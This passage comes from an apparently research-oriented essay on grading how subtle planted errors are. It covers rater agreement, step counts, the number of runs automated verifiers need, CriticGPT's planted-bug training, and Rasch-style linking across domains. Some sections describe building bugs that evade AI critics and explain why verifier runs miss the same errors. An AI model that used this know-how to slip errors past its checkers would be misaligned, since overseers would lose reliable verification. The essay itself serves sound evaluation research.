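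|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Second annotator | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

They put the errors in exactly the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. But the second annotator always counts twice as many steps. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, picks this up:

```
alpha = 1 − (mean squared difference between counts for the same error)
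            / (mean squared difference between any two counts in the table)

      = 1 − 11.7 / 19.5  ≈  0.4
```

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Rank correlation is enough if the researcher only wants to order errors within one domain and the same people count the steps for all of them. If one annotator counts the steps for code errors and the other counts them for factual errors, the code errors could appear to need half as many steps only because the two annotators count differently.

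Merging categories that annotators confuse can improve agreement. Jiang and colleagues first asked annotators to separate claims that the evidence contradicted from claims that it failed to settle. In a check of 100 labels, a new annotator matched the majority only 63% of the time. Merging the two categories raised the match to 90%. For refutations, it may help to merge steps that annotators can't reliably separate, such as reading a value and comparing it with another.

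### Whether step counts predict detection

There is little evidence on whether people miss more errors as the refutation gets longer. In one of the closest tests, *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, elementary school children read essays containing contradictions. They noticed more of the explicit contradictions than of the implicit ones, which required an inference. Even 12-year-olds accepted many essays with seemingly obvious contradictions. The children could recall the information and were capable of drawing the inferences, but apparently didn't do so without a prompt. This suggests that one extra step can matter, but it doesn't show how much difference a fifth or sixth step would make to an adult.

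Experiments with logic puzzles have used longer arguments. In *Reasoning Processes in Propositional Logic* (2010), Strannegård, Ulfsbäcker and colleagues asked eight computer science students whether each of 80 formulas was always true. The length of the shortest proof correlated at almost 0.9 with the time students took to answer correctly.

In a later experiment, Strannegård, Engström and colleagues (2013, *Reasoning About Truth in First-Order Logic*) gave ten students 50 statements about small diagrams of coloured dots and arrows. For false statements, the length of the shortest refutation, or proof that the statement is false, had a correlation of 0.76 with the time successful students took, but only 0.13 with the share of students who were right. Two of the ten students correctly judged a false statement with a five-step refutation, taking a median of 41 seconds. Eight correctly judged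 another that needed 13 steps, taking a median of 60 seconds.

Leaving out the students who answered wrongly may have distorted the times, just as timing only the experts who find an error does. Some students also misunderstood the notation and assumed that two variables always referred to different dots, which could have made a short refutation hard to see. With so few students, the results are suggestive at best, but they are a reason not to assume that more steps mean more misses.

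Part of the problem may be that steps aren't equally hard. Psychologists have a model that allows for this, called the linear logistic test model. It assumes that a person's log-odds of solving an item equal their ability minus the item's difficulty, and it builds the difficulty from the operations involved:

```
difficulty = constant
             + (uses of operation 1) × (difficulty of operation 1)
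             + (uses of operation 2) × (difficulty of operation 2)
             + ...
```

A plain step count treats every operation as equally difficult. A weighted model gives each operation its own difficulty and adds them up. If tracing a line of code adds 0.1 and testing whether one number divides another adds 0.5, a refutation with two divisibility tests would be harder than one with five lines of code, despite having fewer steps. Fischer traces the model to the idea that an item is hard because of the mental operations it requires. Latimer applied it to reading and found that the operations assumed by one theory of comprehension explained most of the variation in how hard the material was to process. Fitting it to planted errors would require enough raters and errors to estimate each operation's difficulty, and a good guess about which operations people use.

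More evidence comes from AI systems, though most of it is from answering questions rather than finding errors. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered every question that needed two linked lookups, but only 67% of those that needed five. The five-lookup result rests on just 21 attempts, and some other models did slightly better with five lookups than with four. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found that a small model reasoned correctly on 53% of questions with two linked steps, 16% with three and 9% with four, while some larger models were much steadier.

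Juran and colleagues ran a more controlled test, in which models had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of premises or contradicted them. They built the problems so that no proof could avoid any of the planned steps:

| Model | 1–3 steps | 4–7 steps | 8–12 steps | 13 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 89% | 40% | 13% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 90% | 45% | 22% | 13% |
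| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low effort | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For gpt-oss-120b, accuracy also fell as the number of steps rose when the number of premises stayed the same, so longer texts don't explain the whole effect. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the number of steps made no difference over this range. One detector could therefore almost always miss an error that takes ten steps to refute, while another catches it easily.

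Wording can also affect accuracy. In 161 of the FLD×2 problems, Juran's team reworded general facts, replacing phrases like "something that" with "everything that", without changing the logic. Accuracy rose by 7 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though the second increase could be due to chance. The team also cites a much larger effect in a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, where renaming the objects and actions reduced the accuracy of older language models from as high as 62.6% to below 5%, even though the required steps were the same.

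## The cost to an automated verifier

An error that one language model nearly always misses may be easy for another to find. A researcher who wants a repeatable measure of subtlety can therefore choose one automated checker, or verifier, and record how much compute, how much money or how many runs it uses to find each error. The verifier can be a language model, a set of tests, a proof checker or a program that looks up facts.

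The researcher has to hold constant the verifier's model, tools and prompt, the settings that control how much its output varies between runs, and the rule for turning that output into a flag. The researcher then sets a target, such as a 95% chance of catching the error, and a limit on false alarms. Without that limit, a program that flags everything would meet the target with almost no computation.

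Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) use a closely related measure in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They limit the share of valid solutions that a verifier may reject, then try to maximise the share of invalid ones it rejects. In one test, gpt-oss-120b repeatedly judged solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, and the share of negative judgments decided the verdict. This method caught none of the invalid solutions when no false rejections were allowed, 38% with a limit of 5%, and 46% with a limit of 10%.

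### Counting the runs

Suppose each run has a chance *q* of catching the error, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To reach a chance *c* of at least one catch, the researcher needs:

```
(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − q)
```

For *q* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.95, this gives 8.4, so the verifier needs nine runs. The number of runs, *n*, grows only logarithmically as the accepted miss rate falls, which *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves for chains of independent checks. Reducing the chance of a miss from 5% to 0.5% takes six more runs, for a total of 15.

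False alarms accumulate too, as they do when reviewers pool their flags. If each run wrongly flags sound material 5% of the time, and one flag is enough to reject an item, nine runs will reject 1 − 0.95⁹ = 37% of the sound items. Requiring more flags lowers that rate but takes more runs:

| Flags needed to reject an item | Runs for a 95% chance of a catch | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 37% |
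| 2 | 14 | 15% |
| 3 | 19 | 7% |
| 4 | 24 | 3% |

With a 5% limit on false alarms, the cost of this error is therefore 24 runs, not nine.

Majority voting would be a poor choice here. If at least five of nine runs had to flag the error, the chance of catching it would fall to 10%, because each run is more likely to miss it than to catch it. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), majority voting barely improved the checking of mathematical proofs, while rejecting a proof after any single flag helped considerably.

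The most efficient method that Huang and colleagues tested checks the whole proof first, then its halves and quarters, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With up to seven checks per proof, GPT-5-mini caught 84% of the flawed proofs in a human-graded set of 300. A single check caught about 68%, judging by their figures. False alarms rose from 8% to 14%.

Some of those false alarms identified real errors that the human graders had missed. When Huang and colleagues examined 20 apparent false alarms from GPT-5, they found nine critical errors, nine minor ones and two baseless objections. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were baseless. A researcher who measures verifier cost should check the items labelled "sound" as carefully as those with planted errors, or a strong verifier will appear to exceed the false alarm limit.

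### Runs that miss the same errors

The formula works for a single error if *q* is the chance of catching that particular error and the verifier's output varies randomly between runs. If the verifier always gives the same output for the same input, a second run won't catch an error that the first run missed.

The formula fails when a researcher uses the average *q* of a whole set. Suppose that on each run a verifier has a 60% chance of catching each error in one half of a set, and no chance of catching those in the other half. Its average *q* is 0.3, so the formula predicts that nine runs will catch 96% of the errors, but they will catch only about 50%.

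Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens when *q* varies more smoothly. The errors that survive the first few runs are mostly ones the verifier tends to miss, so each further run catches a smaller share of the rest. Han simulated a verifier that caught 70% of errors per run, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs on the same error. Half of the answers were wrong to begin with. After ten runs, the independence formula predicted that about 0.0006% of the answers that passed would be wrong, but in the simulation 1.8% were.

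These results come only from simulated data, but real verifiers show a similar pattern. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini look for 109 known errors in 100 mathematics papers. After eight runs, it had still missed roughly 40% of them. On a smaller set of research proofs, a single ordinary review by GPT-5.5 caught 54% of the errors that expert referees had identified, and repeating the review added almost nothing. If each review had an independent 54% chance of catching each error, three reviews would have caught 90%.

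Using several models may not solve the problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight language-model judges. Han cites an experiment in which nine leading judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Some combinations of model versions work better than others. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a proof-writing system in which eight judgments from one version of a model accepted eight incorrect proofs. Eight more judgments from a second version, trained with reinforcement learning, rejected six of those proofs, while eight from a third version rejected only two.

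The full system used 16 judgments from the first two versions and accepted a proof only if all 16 were positive. Allowing up to two negative judgments raised the share of incorrect proofs accepted from about 1% to 17%, so about 16% of the incorrect proofs received only one or two negative judgments. A verifier would need many runs to catch each of those errors reliably.

Changing the procedure can also help, even with the same model. Nie and colleagues used a proposer, which goes through the whole solution and smaller parts of it to suggest possible errors, and a validator, which judges whether each suggested error is real and serious. With a 5% limit on false rejections, this raised gpt-oss-120b's catch rate on the Putnam solutions from 38% to 70%. More rounds of simple voting would not have closed the gap, since its catch rate levelled off as they added judgments. Their explanation is that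 confirming a specific error is easier than finding one, since even a short refutation can take a long time to find.

If *q* is zero, no number of runs will catch the error and the verifier cost is infinite. Running the verifier can't prove that *q* is zero, because *q* might just be very small. In Han's simulations, errors that the verifier never caught looked almost the same after five runs as errors that it caught 3% of the time, but 50 runs were enough to tell them apart. If *n* independent runs all miss an error, the researcher can be 95% confident that reaching a 95% chance of catching it takes more than *n* runs. After 50 misses, the right entry in the results is "more than 50 runs", just as an expert who gives up after 20 minutes has a detection time of "more than 20 minutes".

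### Tools for code, mathematics and facts

Which of the three running examples is hardest to check depends on the tool. Suppose a test program picks a random item from a list of seven, runs the faulty binary search for it and checks the returned position. Each test has a 4/7 chance of exposing the error, which is the fault's failure rate for those inputs. For the statement about 12, a program can try random whole numbers, each with a 1/12 chance of being a counterexample. Neither program can check the year of Curie's prize, but a program that looks up dates in a database of Nobel Prizes can.

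| Verifier | Binary search | Statement about 12 | Curie's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | 4 tests | 35 tests | Never |
| Random tests, using only multiples of 6 for the statement | 4 tests | 5 tests | Never |
| Database of Nobel Prizes | Never | Never | 1 lookup |

The test counts are the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of catching the planted error. They depend on small details of the error as well as on the tool. If the researcher had changed `len(items) - 1` to `len(items) - 2`, the search would miss only the last item. In a list of 1,000 items, random testing would need 2,995 tests to catch that error, but a test suite that always checks both ends of the list would catch it immediately.

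Tests take little computing to run, but someone has to write them, and they may pass a faulty program. Iyengar counts running a test as using no computing, and a call to a language-model judge as using as much as writing a solution. This is reasonable for dividing a computing budget, which is his purpose, but as a measure of subtlety it would assign zero to every error that the tests catch.

Bugs that are hard for a language model to detect may be easy to catch with tests. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes BugFarm, a tool that changes the lines of code to which a model gives the lowest attention weights. In one example, the altered method returned `null`, meaning no object, where it should have returned a collection. A model trained to predict bugs missed this, but almost any test that checked the result would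 catch it. Ibrahimzada and colleagues say they don't expect their bugs to be hard to catch with tests.

In mathematics, a computer algebra program can try cases or simplify an equation, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof. Running these checks usually takes little compute, but translating the argument into formal language may take a lot of work. Barkallah and colleagues note that formalising a piece of research mathematics can take months or years of expert effort. Huang and colleagues cite a system that needed hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens on average to prove one Putnam problem formally. Counting only the compute for the check would therefore make a difficult error look trivial.

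The effort of checking a factual claim depends mainly on whether the verifier can look things up. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models on spotting false citations. The models detected 66% to 73% of the false citations that a language model had written, and at least 92% of those designed to deceive a verifier. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, missed the same 30 false entries, and detecting these may require searching publication databases. A model could probably catch the wrong year for Curie's prize from memory because so many texts mention the correct one, but it would have to guess whether an obscure date had been changed by the same amount.

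The cost of a run also depends on the unit. Iyengar uses this formula to price the output of models of different sizes:

```
cost of a run = (number of parameters)^γ × (number of tokens written)
```

The formula approximates compute with γ = 1, the price that providers charge with γ = 0.7, and the waiting time with γ = 0.5. If two models write the same number of tokens but one has ten times as many parameters, a run of the larger model uses ten times as much compute but costs only five times as much money. If the smaller model needs six runs to catch an error in a proof and the larger one needs a single run to catch an error in a program, catching the error in the proof takes less compute but costs more money.

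A language-model critic can read code, mathematics and factual text, so a researcher could use one critic for all three, with the same prompt and token budget. The compute needed to find an error would then be measured in the same unit in each domain. However, a critic trained heavily on code would need little compute to find code errors, even if people found them no easier than factual errors, so the comparison would reflect the critic's training as much as the errors themselves.

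### The CriticGPT study

OpenAI used a simple version of this measure to make planted bugs harder to find. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained their critic, CriticGPT, from a model in the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted bugs into Python answers that ChatGPT had written, and had to check that a critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts.

The same contractors then compared three model-written criticisms of the altered code with a fourth made from their own descriptions of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues used these ratings to train a reward model, then used that model to train CriticGPT. They twice replaced the critic that the contractors' bugs had to get past. As a result, many of the bugs had to get past ChatGPT, and many others had to get past an early CriticGPT.

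If a critic has a chance *q* of catching a bug in each independent attempt, the chance of at least one miss in three is 1 − *q*³:

| Chance of a catch in one attempt | Chance that the bug passes the one-in-three test |
|---|---|
| 30% | 97% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 80% | 49% |
| 90% | 27% |

A bug that the critic catches four times out of five therefore passes about half the time. A bug that it catches 90% of the time has a 27% chance of passing, which rises to 47% if the contractor runs a second set of three attempts. The test removes bugs that the critic almost always catches, but it can't distinguish a moderately hard bug from one that the critic never finds. It also doesn't account for the critic's false alarms or for whether people would find the bug. McAleese and colleagues report that even this loosely enforced test made the bugs noticeably subtler for critics and for their own research team.

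The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on each example, but even ordinary ChatGPT caught more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to people writing shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, and only then to the difficulty of the bugs. The low human catch rate is therefore weak evidence that the bugs were subtle.

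People found the inserted bugs harder to catch than the bugs raters had already found in ordinary ChatGPT answers. This was partly inevitable, because the second group includes only bugs that someone had noticed. The comparison therefore can't show whether the inserted bugs were harder to catch than ChatGPT's bugs in general.

The critics caught more bugs than people did, but they also reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often. Critics that made more claims caught more bugs. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between bugs caught and false alarms by generating 28 candidate criticisms and selecting one by its reward-model score and the number of passages it quoted. People who worked with CriticGPT caught a similar number of bugs to CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims. Because the groups had different false alarm rates, their catch rates don't show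 how they would compare at the same false alarm rate.

Among models of the same size, how hard the bugs were to detect depended on training. McAleese and colleagues estimated from a rough extrapolation that an ordinary ChatGPT model would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT.

### How the grades age

As models improve, an error that once took twenty runs to find may take only one, and many errors that an older verifier could rank will all take the same number of runs. Nie and colleagues used older, weaker models as verifiers because the newest ones might have solved the test problems outright.

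The order of the errors can also change. In *HALLMARK*, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B had similar overall detection rates but often disagreed about individual citations. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Replacing one model with the other would probably move many errors up or down the ranking, even if the average detection rate barely changed.

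Errors written by newer models may also be harder for an old verifier to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger one. If every error had the average chance of being caught and the runs were independent, the verifier would need three runs to have a 95% chance of catching an error from Llama-3.1-8B, and 17 runs for one from Qwen3-32B. The true difference is probably larger, because the average includes errors that the verifier almost never catches.

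Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models made more superficial mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models more often made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. All the models are now old, but the pattern also held when the team tested reasoning models. A researcher who uses a language model to plant errors should therefore record which model wrote them.

A verifier that is better at solving problems isn't always better at checking answers. The two abilities rose together on mathematics problems of medium difficulty, but on hard problems, the average of the verifiers' rates for accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones levelled off at about 65%. False alarms became more common as difficulty rose. Verifiers often compared the given answer with one they had worked out themselves, and in the hard set, 39% of the false rejections involved a mistake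 in the verifier's own answer. The researcher should therefore measure false alarms on sound items that are as difficult as the flawed ones, because a verifier may exceed the false-alarm limit on hard problems even if it stays within it on easy ones.

Verifier cost is repeatable only while the verifier stays the same. A company can change or withdraw a model it hosts, so it's safer to use a model with public weights and keep a copy of it with the prompt and settings. Even then, the grades describe only what was hard for that model. If the researcher publishes the errors with their explanations, later models may learn them in training, which would lower the measured cost even though the errors are just as subtle.

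Grading thousands of errors with an automated verifier is much cheaper than hiring a panel. It also scores every error on the same scale, which is enough to track how a fixed checker performs on new material or to remove errors that it catches every time.

It is less certain that the verifier's cost predicts which errors people will miss. The bugs that got past OpenAI's critic were also harder for its research team. Ibrahimzada and colleagues had 97 people examine 500 altered programs that had passed existing tests. People found it harder to decide whether a program contained a bug when BugFarm had altered it than when either of two other tools had. These results suggest that, in code, some of the errors that are hard for models are also hard for people. A researcher could test this overlap by giving a human panel a random sample of the graded errors and comparing the share that people catch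 with the verifier's cost, separately for code, mathematics and factual text.

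## What a single scale across domains would require

A researcher can compute the edit distance, inference steps and lookups for the three running errors without an experiment:

| Planted error | Edit distance (characters) | Inference steps | Lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Statement about 12 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Curie's year | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The errors rank differently under these measures. If smaller edits are harder to find, the statement about 12 is the least subtle and the other two errors tie. The binary search is the subtlest and Curie's year the least subtle by inference steps, but Curie's year is the subtlest by lookups.

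The binary search error is at least as subtle as the statement about 12 on all three measures, but even that result depends on how the numbers are written and what counts as one step.

### Three things a scale could be for

The least demanding use of a scale is to rank errors within one domain, for example to rank `<` as a subtler error than `!=` in the binary search. This requires the detectors of interest to agree at least roughly on which code errors are harder to find. A panel of programmers is enough to check that.

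Ranking errors across domains is harder. Programmers and historians would have to agree that the binary search error is subtler than Curie's wrong year. Bramley, in *Subject difficulty* (2011), discusses a similar problem with school exams. When test results fit a single scale, one question is more difficult than another if anyone picked at random has a lower chance of getting it right. By that definition, the code error is subtler only if every detector is less likely to catch it than to catch the wrong year.

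Calling two errors in different domains equally subtle is an even stronger claim, because it requires each detector to be as likely to catch one as the other. Giving code raters and text raters equally hard tests requires this kind of equality. The rule for what counts as a catch, the time limit and the tools must also be comparable.

Showing that two errors are equally subtle also takes more data than showing that they differ. About 90 people per error are usually enough to detect a difference between detection rates of 50% and 70%. If 60% of people catch each of two errors, showing that the rates are within 10 percentage points of each other takes about 410 people per error. Even then, the result applies only to the average person, and individuals may find one error much easier than the other.

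### When detectors disagree about the order

Suppose error A is in a program and error B is in a history article. A programmer and a fact-checker have these chances of catching them:

| | Error A | Error B |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 80% | 40% |
| Fact-checker | 30% | 60% |

The simplest model with a single scale is the Rasch model. Like the linear logistic test model, it sets the log-odds that a detector catches an error equal to the detector's ability minus the error's difficulty.

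The odds are the chance of a catch divided by the chance of a miss, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. If we subtract a detector's log-odds for B from the same detector's log-odds for A, the ability cancels out. What remains is the difficulty of B minus the difficulty of A, which should be the same for both detectors:

```
programmer:     ln( (0.8/0.2) / (0.4/0.6) ) = ln(6)   =  1.79
fact-checker:   ln( (0.3/0.7) / (0.6/0.4) ) = ln(2/7) = −1.25
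```

No pair of difficulties can differ by both 1.79 and −1.25. If a researcher fits the model anyway, with equal numbers of attempts in each cell, it predicts that the programmer catches A 62% of the time and B 58%, while the fact-checker catches A 48% of the time and B 42%. These predictions make A slightly easier for both people, but the fact-checker actually catches B twice as often as A.

Replacing the log-odds with another curve doesn't help. If the chance of catching an error depends only on ability minus difficulty, and rises with that difference, then for any two errors of different difficulty, everyone must find the same one easier.

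A common extension of the model lets the chance of a catch rise faster with ability for some errors than for others. It could describe a weak detector who catches A 30% of the time and B 40%, and a strong one who catches A 80% of the time and B 60%. But then which error is subtler depends on the detector's ability. The extension still can't place the programmer and the fact-checker on a single ability scale, because the programmer is better at catching A and the fact-checker is better at catching B.

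Test designers say a set of items has invariant item ordering when everyone finds the same items harder. Sijtsma and van der Ark (2021), in *Advances in nonparametric item response theory for scale construction in quality-of-life research*, report that a whole set of items rarely has this property. In their example, 759 patients with lower-limb disorders answered 15 questions about problems climbing stairs. Most of the problems kept roughly the same order, but climbing "in a different way" had a different position for patients with low scores. Since the order can change among questions on a single topic, it could easily change between code and history.

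### Separate abilities for each domain

The model can fit both the programmer and the fact-checker if each has one ability for code and another for text, but it then no longer puts code and text errors on a single scale. Adding 1 to everyone's text ability and 1 to the difficulty of every text error leaves every predicted detection rate unchanged, so we can't use detection rates to tell whether text errors are harder or raters are worse at checking text.

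Settling this requires evidence or an assumption from outside the data. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which compares language models' performance in different languages, assumes that a multiple-choice question is equally difficult in every language. Under that assumption, any difference in a model's results on the same question across languages must come from its ability in each language.

The assumption of equal difficulty may not hold even for translations. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of the same questions separately in each language. For a set of school mathematics problems, the difficulty rankings agreed only moderately across languages, with a Kendall's W of 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement, though some of the disagreement may be noise in the estimates. In a second set, the rankings were more consistent for science than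 for other subjects. A bug in a binary search can't be translated into a wrong date, so the assumption would be much harder to defend between code and factual text.

### Defining subtlety by one panel

One reply is that a scale doesn't have to work for everyone. A researcher could choose one reference panel and define an error's subtlety as the share of that panel that misses it. Every error in every domain would then have a number, and the numbers would give one consistent ranking.

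The order now depends on who is on the panel. If half the members are like the programmer and half are like the fact-checker, 55% catch A and 50% catch B. If only a quarter are like the programmer, 42.5% catch A and 55% catch B. The order reverses as the programmers' share of the panel passes three-sevenths, or about 43%.

Subtlety defined this way also doesn't predict how other detectors will do. Suppose the evenly split panel also checks error C, which programmers catch 80% of the time and fact-checkers 20%. Half the panel catches C, the same share as for B. But a team of fact-checkers would catch B three times as often as C, so treating the two errors as equally hard would be misleading. The panel's scale is still useful if the raters doing the work have the same mix of skills as the panel.

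Researchers who compare school subjects have had the same difficulty. Bramley describes an analysis by Robert Coe that placed 34 subjects from the GCSE, the exams pupils in England take at about 16, on one scale of "general academic ability". Latin was among the hardest subjects in that analysis but the easiest in a Dutch analysis of pre-university exams. The exams and pupils were different, so each result may be right for its own population.

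The Dutch researchers first used a model that gave each pupil a single ability. It predicted that pupils who had mostly chosen science would do almost as well in French and German as pupils who had mostly chosen languages. That was implausible, because the science pupils had done worse in the compulsory Dutch and English exams. This problem disappeared when the researchers allowed for several abilities.

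Bramley also points out a risk of circularity. If "general academic ability" just means whatever the subjects have in common, it's unclear what a subject's difficulty on that scale means. "General skill at finding errors" would have the same problem. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, found no consensus on the best way to compare subjects in *Inter-Subject Comparability of Exam Standards in GCSE and A Level* (2015). Its *Inter-subject comparability in GCSEs and A levels in summer 2023* found that the subjects' order of difficulty changed over the three years studied.

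### Linking designs

Linking puts difficulty values from different domains on one scale, using detectors or items that the domains share. *Uncommon Measures* (1999), a National Research Council report on linking American school tests, describes a design that uses a third test as an anchor. One group takes tests A and C, another takes B and C, and the results on C connect A and B. The anchor has to cover the same content as the tests it connects. It's hard to see what short test could do that for both computer programs and history articles, so links between domains mostly depend on shared detectors.

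One design uses raters who are qualified in more than one domain, such as historians who can program. Each rater checks errors in both. Bramley describes a simple way to estimate the difference in difficulty between two items from people who have attempted both. For a code error and a text error, it gives:

```
how much subtler the text error is
    = ln( raters who caught only the code error
          / raters who caught only the text error )
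```

Raters who caught both errors or neither don't affect the estimate. A researcher with three domains can check whether the estimates fit together, using a different group of raters for each pair:

| Pair of errors | Caught only the first | Caught only the second | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, text | 120 | 40 | Text subtler by 1.1 |
| Code, mathematics | 100 | 50 | Mathematics subtler by 0.7 |
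| Mathematics, text | 60 | 90 | Mathematics subtler by 0.4 |

The top two rows imply that the text error is subtler than the mathematical one by about 0.4, but the bottom row shows the opposite. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, so these errors don't fit on a single scale for these raters. Bramley argues that researchers should always be prepared to conclude that two subjects are "not comparable".

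This design assumes that people qualified in two domains have the same balance of skills as the raters under test. Historians who program might be much better at history than at programming, which would make the code errors look too subtle. Exam researchers have a similar problem because pupils choose their subjects. *The effect of subject choice on the apparent relative difficulty* investigates this problem by simulating 10,000 pupils whose grades had nearly the same distribution in mathematics, physics, chemistry and art.

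Checking two sets of material also takes longer, so raters may be tired by the second. The National Research Council summarises a study of 2,824 North Carolina students in which the order of the questions affected their scores. Researchers can randomise the order, or split one pool of raters at random and give each half a single domain. Splitting the pool avoids the added fatigue, but the paired formula no longer works because no rater has attempted both errors.

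Another design has one panel check errors in every domain, including domains in which some members have no training. AI systems make this affordable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 AI models to place 38 benchmarks on one scale of difficulty. Most models had not taken every benchmark, but each had taken more than three, so the benchmarks were connected through the models they shared. The formula is close to the Rasch model:

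```
score = σ( slope of the benchmark × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty) )
```

Here σ is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds into a number between 0 and 1. Each model has a single capability, so adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty only moves the zero point. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older and easier benchmark.

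They acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which also involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Compared with a panel of Gemini models, a panel of mostly Claude models would therefore make coding look easier relative to working with images.

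Using one panel for every domain assumes that the panel's balance of skills is the right standard for the raters under test. A single panel also works badly for errors that hardly anyone catches. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because so few models did well on them.

A third design uses documents that combine code, mathematics and factual text, such as a report with a program, a derivation and some historical background. The researcher plants one error in a randomly chosen part of each document. The same reader then checks all three parts in one sitting, with the same tools and the same expectation of finding an error.

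Comparing domains within mixed documents assumes that readers divide their attention as they would if they checked each part separately. A reader who spends eight of ten minutes on the program may miss a wrong date that they would easily notice in a biography. Recording the time spent on each part would reveal the imbalance, but not what the reader would have caught with more time. Mixed documents also don't control for differences in skill, since a reader may be a better programmer than historian.

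The National Research Council reserves the word "equating" for versions of one test built to the same plan. If two tests measure different things, a researcher can use people's scores on one to predict their scores on the other, which the Council calls projection. If the same raters reviewed both code and text, a study could use the number of code errors a rater caught to predict how many text errors they will catch. This may be useful, but it doesn't establish that a particular code error is as subtle as a particular text error.

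Even links between similar tests can depend on who takes them. In a large 1970s study that linked eight American reading tests, the relationships between the tests were similar for boys and girls but differed between racial groups. Code and factual text have much less in common than two reading tests, so a link between them should be checked separately for each kind of rater.

### Adjusting for the mix of errors

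If a study has a defensible way to label errors as easy or hard in both domains, it can remove the effect of having more hard errors in one domain. This is called standardisation. Suppose raters get these results:

| | Easy errors | Caught | Hard errors | Caught | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80 | 80% | 20 | 30% | 70% |
| Factual text | 40 | 85% | 60 | 40% | 58% |

The raters seem better at checking code. But they caught more of the text errors in both groups, and the overall rate for text is lower only because most of the text errors were hard. Giving easy and hard errors equal weight reverses the order:

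```
code:  0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%
text:  0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 40% = 62.5%
```

The weights should reflect the study's purpose. If 90% of the errors in real work are easy, weighting by that share gives standardised rates of 75% for code and 80.5% for text. Text has the higher rate under any weights that are the same in both domains, because the raters caught a larger share of both kinds of error in text.

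The choice of weights also affects precision. With equal weights, the 20 hard code errors count for half of the code score. If raters caught six of them, with one rater checking each error, the 95% Wilson interval for that detection rate runs from 15% to 52%.

The result also requires "easy" and "hard" to mean the same thing in both domains. Suppose the people who graded the text errors were too quick to call them hard, and 20 of the 60 hard ones would have counted as easy by the standard used for code. If raters caught 16 of those 20, moving them gives:

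| | Easy errors | Caught | Hard errors | Caught | Rate with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80 | 80% | 20 | 30% | 55% |
| Factual text, relabelled | 60 | 83% | 40 | 20% | 52% |

Changing how errors are labelled for subtlety can give code the higher standardised detection rate, even though the same errors were caught. Standardisation needs a link between the domains to define the subtlety groups, so it can't replace that link. A study without one could recalculate the rates under several plausible labellings and report whether the domains stay in the same order.

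AI benchmark scores also depend on the mix of questions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) selected questions that mainly required knowledge of natural science, and Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% correctly. They calculated that repeating the hardest questions many times would reduce its average to below 40%, but its ability score, the difficulty level at which it has a 50% chance of being right, would still be 4.3.

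### A single score or a profile

A researcher can report several measures for each error instead of a single score. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues did this for 16,108 benchmark questions, using GPT-4o and written rubrics to rate each one on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of social science. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on.

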